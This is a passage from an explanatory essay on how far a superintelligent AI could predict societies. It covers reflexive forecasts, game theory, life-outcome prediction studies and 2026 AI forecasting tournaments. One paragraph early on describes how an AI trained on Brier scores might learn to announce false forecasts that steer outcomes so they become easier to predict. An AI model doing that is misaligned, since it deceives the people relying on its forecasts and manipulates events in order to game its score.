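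Scriven pointed out that elections may violate the condition about jumps. Suppose a candidate has 52% support, but 5% of all voters will switch to her opponent if a poll predicts that she will win. Any forecast above 50% produces a result of 47%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no public forecast can be right. Jumps like this should be rarer if voters differ in how they react, because they would then switch at many different forecast levels. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may also have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

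Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the announcement. A superintelligence could probably estimate this better than people can, but it might also learn by trial and error. In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term performative prediction for models that change the data they are trying to predict. They studied what happens when the forecaster keeps refitting the model to the latest results. In the petrol example, a forecast of 80% leads to a result of 60%, which becomes the next forecast and leads to 50%, then 45%, and so on towards 40%, with the error halving each time.

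This works only if people don't react too strongly. If the share were 1 − 1.5 × forecast, 40% would still be correct, but a forecast of 50% would lead to 25%, then 62.5%, then about 6%, moving further from 40% each time. A forecaster who only copied the latest result would never reach 40%, though one who knew the formula could solve it and announce 40% straight away.

Reflexive predictions also undermine the usual way of scoring forecasters. Suppose the first formula gives the chance of a single event, such as a run on a bank. A forecast of 40% is honest and correct, and its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 0% instead, the chance falls to 20% and the expected score improves to 0.20. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here the forecaster does better by announcing a false figure that makes the outcome easier to predict. An AI trained on this score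 might learn to do the same.

Some situations have several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, because each wants the emptier road. Bank customers are trackers, because each wants to withdraw their money only if the others do. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a prediction of calm would come true, and so would a prediction of panic. Nobody could know the outcome beforehand by studying the customers, since it depends on what they come to expect. A completely trusted AI could still know the outcome, because its announcement would decide it. This is closer to control than to foresight, and it depends on trust. If people act on only half of what they hear, an announcement that seven in eight customers will withdraw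 their money might lead only seven in sixteen to do so.

### Opponents who predict each other

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story to argue that perfect foresight can defeat itself. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty is following in a faster train. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at the only stop on the way, Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can predict that and go to Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on, and so on without end.

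Morgenstern and John von Neumann resolved the chase in their 1944 book on game theory by letting the players choose at random. They gave Moriarty these scores, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Holmes's best strategy is to get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. If Moriarty goes to Dover, his average score is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If he goes to Canterbury, it is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100, which is also 40. Moriarty gains nothing from knowing the odds, however intelligent he is. If he could foresee Holmes's actual choice, he would always score 100.

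A superintelligence in Moriarty's position could therefore know the exact probability of each of its opponent's options and still be unable to predict which one the opponent would choose. The opponent's choice must be truly random, because people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns, such as alternating too often. A quantum device would avoid these patterns. Having more options also helps. In a Cold War example, Scriven supposed that the United States could stop 75% of attacks on a city if it concentrated all its missile defences there. If the attacker picked one of two cities at random, the United States would have a 37.5% chance of stopping the attack. With five cities, its chance would be 15%.

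Learning how an opponent behaves by playing against them many times can also fail. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use. In one such game, two players each repeatedly show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and neither knows exactly how much the other values each result. Unless a player's prediction makes heads and tails exactly equally attractive, only one of them is the rational choice. But an opponent who had learned to predict that choice would exploit it, which would make it the wrong choice.

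The result applies to players who learn only from each other's actions. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code would have much more information. The result also requires perfect rationality. In 2003 Foster and Young described players who test and replace their theories about each other and who choose nearly the best reply rather than exactly the best. Such players come close to a stable pattern of play most of the time. An AI may therefore be able to predict imperfect opponents, including people, in games where it could not learn to predict a perfectly rational equal.

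### Why markets can't reveal everything

Market prices could save a superintelligence some of this work, since they combine what many people know. But Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot fully reveal information that is costly to collect. If they did, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, so nobody would pay to collect it and prices would have no information to reveal.

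Market prices settle somewhere between uninformed and fully accurate. Suppose researching a company costs $1,000, and the trading profit from doing so is $5,000 minus $100 for every trader who does the research, because each one's trades push the price closer to the right value. Traders will keep joining until the profit equals the cost, which happens at 40 traders. If AI reduced the cost to $100, the number would rise to 49. Prices would become more accurate, but they would still have to leave traders enough profit to pay for the research.

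This limits what an AI can learn from prices, but not what it can find out for itself. It could profit from better information only until the price reflected it, and other traders might learn from the AI's trades, as the driver did from the insurance agent.

### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Karl Popper gave the broadest argument against predicting a society from within. He set it out in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and its main steps are:

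1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future.
3. Therefore, no society can predict the future course of its own history.

The first step is hard to deny, since nobody could have foreseen the politics of the Cold War without foreseeing nuclear weapons. The argument for the second is that anyone who could state a future discovery in full, with the grounds for believing it, would already have made it. A physicist who worked out Einstein's equations in 1900 would have discovered general relativity then, rather than predicting its discovery in 1915. Popper thought the same was true of calculating machines and groups of predictors.

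He had tried to support such limits in 1950 by arguing from Gödel's theorem that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer certain mathematical questions about itself. Rummens and Cuypers object that a better predictor could refuse to consider such questions, which would make its response easy to predict. The argument about discoveries doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

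People can often predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. Engineers can expect solar panels to become cheaper without knowing which improvements will lower the price. In 2025, a forecaster could have expected AI to solve more open problems in mathematics the following year, but would have needed something close to a proof to be nearly certain that the Exponential Time Hypothesis would turn out to be false. Popper accepted that his argument leaves room for many kinds of social prediction. The argument is strongest where history depends on the details of a discovery, as it might if anyone could afford to build a new weapon.

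The argument is also about societies predicting themselves, so it doesn't rule out a more capable predictor on the outside. A teacher who knows algebra can predict much of what a class will learn next month. A superintelligence might already know the physics that people were about to discover and work out what they would do with it. It would still have to predict when they would find it, which could depend on funding, accidents and personalities. And it would remain an outsider only as long as its knowledge had no effect on people. Once it published a cure or sold an invention, society's future would depend partly on what the AI discovered next.

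The AI would then have to predict its own discoveries. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, propose that no intelligent system can be certain what its own deliberation will conclude before it deliberates. They admit they can't derive this from first principles, but it is plausible for discoveries. An AI could run a copy of itself on a faster computer to see what it would discover, but the copy would have to make the discovery, so the AI would only be getting it sooner.

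Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that nobody can have a simple method for predicting whether a highly intelligent AI will behave safely, because the AI could use the method to skip its own deliberation. This doesn't follow if the method predicts only the general outcome. A chess program can't work out its moves from the prediction that it will beat a beginner. Similarly, an AI could be confident that it would find a better battery within a year without knowing what the battery would be made of.

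Rival AIs would be harder to predict. If an AI had a copy of its rival, the same information as the rival and a much faster computer, it could run the copy ahead of the rival and see what it discovered. But only one of two rivals can have the much faster computer, and the other could make itself harder to predict by keeping some data secret or making some choices at random. The future would therefore be easier to predict for an AI with no serious rivals than for one of several AIs with similar abilities, each of which might be about to discover something the others had missed.

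## How predictable are human lives and societies?

Most people never hear what a forecaster expects of them, so they can't try to prove the forecast wrong. Its accuracy should then depend mainly on the available data and how well the forecaster uses it. Over the past decade, researchers have tested this by giving many teams the same detailed records of people's lives.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

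The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It drew on a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents, and later the child and a teacher, and visited homes to test the child's vocabulary and observe the surroundings. By the time the children were nine, the researchers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

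The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), the family's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. Teams could study the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using

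R² = 1 − (model's squared errors / squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Among 160 teams, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9).

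Salganik and colleagues also built a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many were less accurate.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. Nearly all of them were wrong about the same children. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that the results had really surprised him. He doubted that any method would do much better with the same data, or that another 13,000 variables would help much. He was less sure about adding families: "if we had a million times more families, who knows?"

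### Why the predictions failed

Sara McLanahan, who had led the family study since the late 1990s, gave Princeton's school of public affairs two possible explanations (Princeton SPIA, 2020): luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction.

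They divide a model's average squared error into two parts. A model must make the same prediction for all children who have the same values on every variable, and its best possible prediction is their true average. *Irreducible error* is the spread of the children's actual results around that average. *Learning error* comes from the gap between the model's prediction and that average.

Suppose half of the children in such a group have an average grade of 2.5 and the other half 3.5. The best prediction is 3.0, which is wrong by 0.5 for every child, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 instead adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29. A better method could remove the learning error but not the irreducible error.

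The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey before the prediction her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Three other cases, on a scale from 1 to 4, show how far off the predictions could be:

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the variables missed |
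|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term studying in the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents gave her a home |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the lowest survey answer, "not very close" |

These explanations benefit from hindsight. Other children may have played games in the basement without their grades suffering, and 40 interviews can't show how often such events matter. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra variables that would have greatly improved the predictions.

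Their irreducible error also depends on which variables the researchers collected, so it is not the same as irreducible uncertainty. Part of it is epistemic uncertainty, because a better question about Hennessey's mother or a record of who looked after Lola would have reduced it. Charles's term in the basement is a better candidate for something nobody could have known when he was nine.

More data can therefore help in one way and hurt in another:

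| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More families | No change | Falls |
| More variables per family | Falls | May rise |
| Better learning method | No change | Falls |

Adding variables may increase learning error because there are more possible patterns to tell apart. With only 1,000 variables, a model that considers each one alone and every pair has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from. Expert knowledge could make up for the shortage of families, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has enough of it. A superintelligence might have enough if it had learned from millions of case files, biographies and earlier studies, because it would then know a great deal about which patterns to expect before it saw the first family. That knowledge could remove much of the learning error, but it would not have revealed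 that Bella's father was going to die.

### Have the scores improved?

The Challenge predates modern AI, and its six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they were by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. On the outcomes included in both projects, the scores were similar to those of the 2017 winners.

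A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But predicting these didn't require a sophisticated model. For height at 15, a model that used only the child's sex and height for their age at nine did about as well as the best model. Across all outcomes, the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01.

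Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, so their results provide little evidence about current AI. They say it is an open question how well newer methods would perform on these data.

In 2023, Danish researchers introduced life2vec, a model that represents a person's jobs, incomes, diagnoses and house moves as a sequence of symbols, like words in a text. It processes the sequence with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Life2vec was better than earlier models at predicting which Danes would die within four years.

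A Dutch competition later tested life2vec against other methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All could use a detailed survey, and 12 teams also worked with government registers covering about six million people.

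The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines two percentages. The best register model picked out 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one. Its F1 was therefore 2 × 0.64 × 0.55 / (0.64 + 0.55) = 0.59.

| Model | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age and partnership | Registers | 0.19 |
| life2vec, adapted to the task | Registers | 0.57 |
| Language model, adapted to the task | Registers | 0.57 |
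| Best entry (decision trees) | Registers | 0.59 |
| People's stated plans to have children | Survey | 0.64 |
| Best entry (decision trees) | Survey | 0.76 |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because more of the people in the survey sample had a child. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the best register score. So a survey of about 1,400 people whose outcomes were known was at least as useful as decades of official records on millions. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child.

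Scores on these tasks have hardly moved. But the teams submitted their entries in 2024, and language models have improved a lot since, so a 2026 model might do better. Still, there are signs that missing information was a bigger problem than weak methods. Very different methods reached similar scores, and adding people to the register data helped little beyond about 100,000. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. But giving the best survey model the register model's predictions raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

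Reports of better scores also need careful checking. In the podcast *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says he and Arvind Narayanan found major flaws in models that claimed to predict civil wars. The main problem was leakage, in which information about the answers gets into the data a model learns from. After they corrected it, the complex models did no better than a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor says the most misleading myth about AI is that it can predict the future. Flaws in particular models are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and forecasting tournaments now test AI on wars and elections more directly.

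### A best score is not a ceiling

The best score so far shows only that predictions can be at least that accurate. If 160 teams fail to predict an outcome well, that is good evidence about the methods they tried and the data they had, but another method or an additional survey question could still improve the predictions. To find an upper limit on accuracy, researchers need to know how much the outcome would vary if everything the forecaster could know stayed the same.

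Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to do this for Twitter. They first predicted how many times users would share a post, before anyone had shared it. They had 852 million posts with links from February 2015, along with details of the topics, the people who posted them and how well those people's earlier posts had done. Their best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data, compared with about 0.34 in an earlier study. Almost all of this accuracy came from a single variable, the user's past success, and what the post was about added almost nothing.

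More than half of the variation remained unexplained, which could have been due to luck or missing data. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of seven million users. They knew everything about the network and the appeal of each post, and could run the same post from the same user many times. Any variation between those runs was due to chance.

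With perfect knowledge, and posts that all had the same appeal, prediction could be much more accurate than on the real Twitter. But small errors in judging a post's appeal, or slight differences in appeal between posts, substantially lowered the limit on accuracy. For example, suppose each person who shares a post leads, on average, 0.9 others to share it. The expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 shares. If the true figure is 0.95, the expected total is 20, so a forecaster who estimates 0.9 will be wrong by a factor of two. Even a forecaster who knows that the figure is exactly 0.9 will often be far off. In the simplest model of this process, about 41% of such posts get no further than the first person, while a few spread so widely that the standard deviation is 30 shares.

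Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is close to the scores they achieved. This conclusion depends on how closely their artificial network resembles Twitter and how precisely anyone could measure appeal. A superintelligence might measure it much better than they could.

A superintelligent AI could also wait to see how a post starts to spread before predicting how far it will go. Martin and colleagues only considered predictions made in advance, because they wanted to know what makes a post succeed. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) found that forecasts are much better once a post has begun to spread. It used the first stages of a cascade of shares to predict how much further the cascade would grow. Similarly, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings.

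### The same songs in eight worlds

Real people have also taken part in an experiment like Martin and colleagues' simulation. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the results of Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The software assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

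Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. The results became even less predictable when the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more noticeable.

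Comparing outcomes across parallel worlds gives an upper limit on how accurate forecasts can be. Suppose song A gets 10% of downloads in one world and 30% in another, while song B gets 5% and 15%. The best forecast for each song is its average, 20% for A and 10% for B. The average squared error of these forecasts is 62.5, compared with 87.5 for predicting the overall average of 15% every time. The highest possible R² is therefore 1 − 62.5/87.5, or about 0.29. If these worlds are typical, no amount of studying the songs could raise R² above that.

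This is much closer to a true limit on prediction than the best score in a competition, but it applies only to forecasters who don't know the individual visitors. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same mix of visitors, but different individuals. Someone who knew each visitor's taste and the order in which they would arrive might have foreseen some of the differences between the worlds. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to rerun the experiment with the same people after erasing their memories.

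### How much room is there for births?

Nobody can rerun a person's life to see how much depended on luck, but simulations based on biology can help estimate this. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose chance of having a child depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child within three years. Luck determined how long it took to conceive, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whether contraception failed. A model given all three facts about each simulated person still made mistakes. For the survey group, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 if failed contraception caused 1% of births and 0.86 if it caused 17%.

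The best real score was 0.76, so there seems to be considerable room for improvement. To achieve all of that improvement, a model would have to identify between 83% and 99% of the people who had a child, without more false alarms. The best entry identified 66%, up from 58% at the start of the competition.

The true ceiling could be lower, because the simulated people never changed their minds or split up, and those who wanted a child started trying at once. It could also be higher, since genes and health might explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the role of chance. Their ceiling applies only to forecasts made at the end of 2020. Someone who kept watching after that would know about most births months in advance.

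### From individuals to societies

A forecaster who can't predict what will happen to one person may still be able to predict what will happen to a million. Martin and colleagues point out that the earlier Twitter model explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts, yet its predictions were almost exactly right on average. Cantrell and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect. Measures that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because random variations in the answers partly cancel out.

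Chance differences between individuals can largely average out across a whole country. About 15% of the 5.9 million people in the Dutch registers had a child within three years. If each person had an independent 15% chance, nobody could predict who would become a parent, but the total would typically differ from the expected 880,000 by about 900, or 0.1%.

In reality, the chances are not independent, because a recession or a pandemic can change the plans of millions of couples at once. Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from such shared causes, so a superintelligence could predict the total very accurately only if it could foresee them.

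When people copy each other, individual accidents can grow instead of cancelling out. In the Music Lab experiment, a few early downloads made a song look popular, which led more people to download it. Fashions, bank runs and revolutions may work in a similar way. To predict them, a forecaster might need to know who will act first and who will be watching, as well as what everyone wants.

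## Have AI forecasters passed the best humans, and how much room is left above them?

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had found the flaws in the civil-war models, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. Forecasting tournaments can test this prediction. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI will far outperform people at only a few real-world mental tasks. AI far outperforms people at chess because people calculate slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters little in most areas. They expect chance to limit how accurately anyone can forecast wars and elections, and they believe that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

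If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is almost no room for improvement in political forecasting, and a superintelligence would know little more about next year's elections than a good team of people does now. The word "meaningfully" leaves some room for dispute. They say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, so if AI won narrowly, and only because its probabilities were better calibrated, that might not count against their claim.

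A fair test needs questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the forecasting website Metaculus says it distrusts earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans because most of them came from questions about past events. A model may have been trained on the outcome or found it on a web page with the wrong date. In one such study, an AI's Brier score on 177 questions was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). But the researchers had statistically adjusted the AI's probabilities and not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the AI scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

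### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs its own contest, FutureEval, on events that have not happened yet. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus also chose ten professional forecasters, based on their records on the site, to answer 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts or discussions, and made their own forecasts in the last 90 minutes before each question closed.

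Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so no bot could join the team through lucky guesses on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If an event happened, the bot team's score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of zero is a tie. If the bots had given the event 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.5 / 0.6), or about −18. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for every season with a human team:

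| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots' score rose from −20.03 to −0.26 within a year, closing nearly all of the gap with the professionals. If every question had been yes-or-no, the first score would mean that where the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. The second would mean they gave it 59.8%.

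The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. But Wilson's figures imply that the true gap could plausibly be about six points in either direction. The best individual professionals were also still ahead, with four of the ten ranking above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The tie also depends on choosing good bots, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

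This is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since the professionals worked as a team and could use software. But the questions covered business, sport and climate as well as geopolitics, and all resolved within a few months.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. Software generates half of the benchmark's questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

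In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. The Institute said the results fit a tie better than a win for AI.

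The economist Tim Harford explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that always answering 50% scores 50 on ForecastBench's index, and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. One way to score 68.9 is to give a 68.9% chance to everything that happens and a 31.1% chance to everything that doesn't, which is a Brier score of 0.311², or about 0.097. Harford calls such a score "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience". The index does not show how much of the gap between 69 and 100 any forecaster could close.

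In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete against each other on about fifty questions over a season. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that humans took the first two places in the spring Cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander cited the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best people.

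Luck can strongly affect a ranking based on fifty questions. Partway through the summer, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, so the Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval about who forecasts better.

Betting profits are also hard to interpret. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander points out that good human forecasters beat prediction markets too. But they may need hours to find and analyse each mispriced bet, whereas a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The profits could come from speed and persistence rather than greater accuracy.

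### Old human forecasts and visible prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone, and have not competed since. Experiments have found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. Today's AI systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

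FutureEval avoids these problems because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same week and can discuss them with each other. Its near-tie is therefore the better evidence, and it makes the ForecastBench result more believable.

Good Judgment also objects that entrants can copy the market. On market questions, they can see a recent market price, and one early model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether entrants added anything to those prices. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions by 11 August, 442 did reliably worse than the market, and none did reliably better after a correction for the lucky wins expected in so many tests.

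Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, which is a reason to judge them without the correction, and without it both beat the market. Dominus also made the test harder by using the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was slightly more accurate than the ten-day-old price that entrants saw. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries beat the older price, though some may have done so by luck or because the entrants looked up the newer price.

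ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't shown the market price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, and they would have scored 70.9 by copying it exactly. These models had no tools for looking up news, so the better entrants probably depend on the price less. Still, some of AI's apparent skill on market questions comes from the people who set the prices.

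The Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI on US interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut, which its forecasters put at 100% when market prices implied a little over 90%. One correct forecast of a very likely event is weak evidence that they consistently beat the market.

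### Why a tie settles so little

If the accuracy of AI forecasters keeps rising steadily, it will at some point pass the human level, and around that time nobody will be able to tell the two apart. If the human level is the predictive ceiling, AI will improve until it matches the best people and then stop. Either way, we should expect a tie at about the time AI reaches the human level.

The bot team gained 1.0 point between the spring and summer 2026 contests, which is too small a change to show a trend. Leading models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on a similar Metaculus scale, which would come to about 3.6 points over those four months. The smaller gain could be a slowdown, but the scores are so noisy that even a gain of 3.6 points would not have been statistically distinguishable from zero.

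The size of the teams' disagreement is more informative. Two teams at the ceiling would give the same probability on every question, and these two didn't. The margin of error in the spring results implies that scores on single questions typically differed from the average by about 18 points, as they would if one team had said 50% and the other 60%. At least one team was therefore making avoidable errors, and probably both were, since they did about equally well.

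That shows there is some room for improvement, but not that there is a lot. If forecasts of 50% and 60% are equally accurate overall, replacing both with 55% improves the Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. The room for improvement could be much greater, because both teams may make the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

De Neufville points out that forecasting bots match professionals even though they can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident, and occasionally apply probability wrongly. Fixing these faults should improve the bots' forecasts, which is a reason to doubt that AI has reached its limit.

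He also in effect disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that speed doesn't matter here. People often rely on judgement in forecasting because a full analysis would take too long. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. A human team could have done this too, but probably not for every question.

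### Has forecasting any room at the top?

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Alexander estimates a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Alexander is replying to Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may already be close to the limit.

Reeves's evidence is a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and colleagues, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports results and on how much money films would make. For American football, the model used only which team was playing at home and how often each team had won. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the model's for sport and 6% smaller for films. If thousands of people betting money can hardly improve on a formula with two or three inputs, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance.

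Alexander replies that the same numbers can look large. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced its error by 0.8 points, and switching from that model to the market reduced the error by another 0.4, half as much as the records had. Sports leagues also try to make their games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. The markets' advantage was still small.

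Politics differs from sports because many political questions have fairly obvious answers. Sports markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.04 Brier points, but Metaculus professionals beat the same forecaster by 0.13. Alexander concludes that the sports figures can't be a limit on geopolitical forecasting. He is right, but this doesn't show that much room remains above the professionals. Easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, increase their advantage over the 50% forecaster without showing how much better a forecaster could do.

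### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander uses an approximate scale based on Metaculus scores:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose AI | 20 |
| Large crowd of forecasters | 25 |
| Best specialised AI | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

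He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, at how well an AI could forecast. For each, he takes an improvement that has already happened and assumes that the best possible AI would beat the best people by a similar amount.

One way to estimate the ceiling is to add the gap between the simple models in the 2010 study and prediction markets to the best human performance, which gives 56.

Another is the success of Samotsvety. In 2010, people would probably have guessed that professionals, who scored 35, were near the maximum. Samotsvety's published record suggests a score of about 50, 15 points higher. A further 15 points would put the ceiling at 65.

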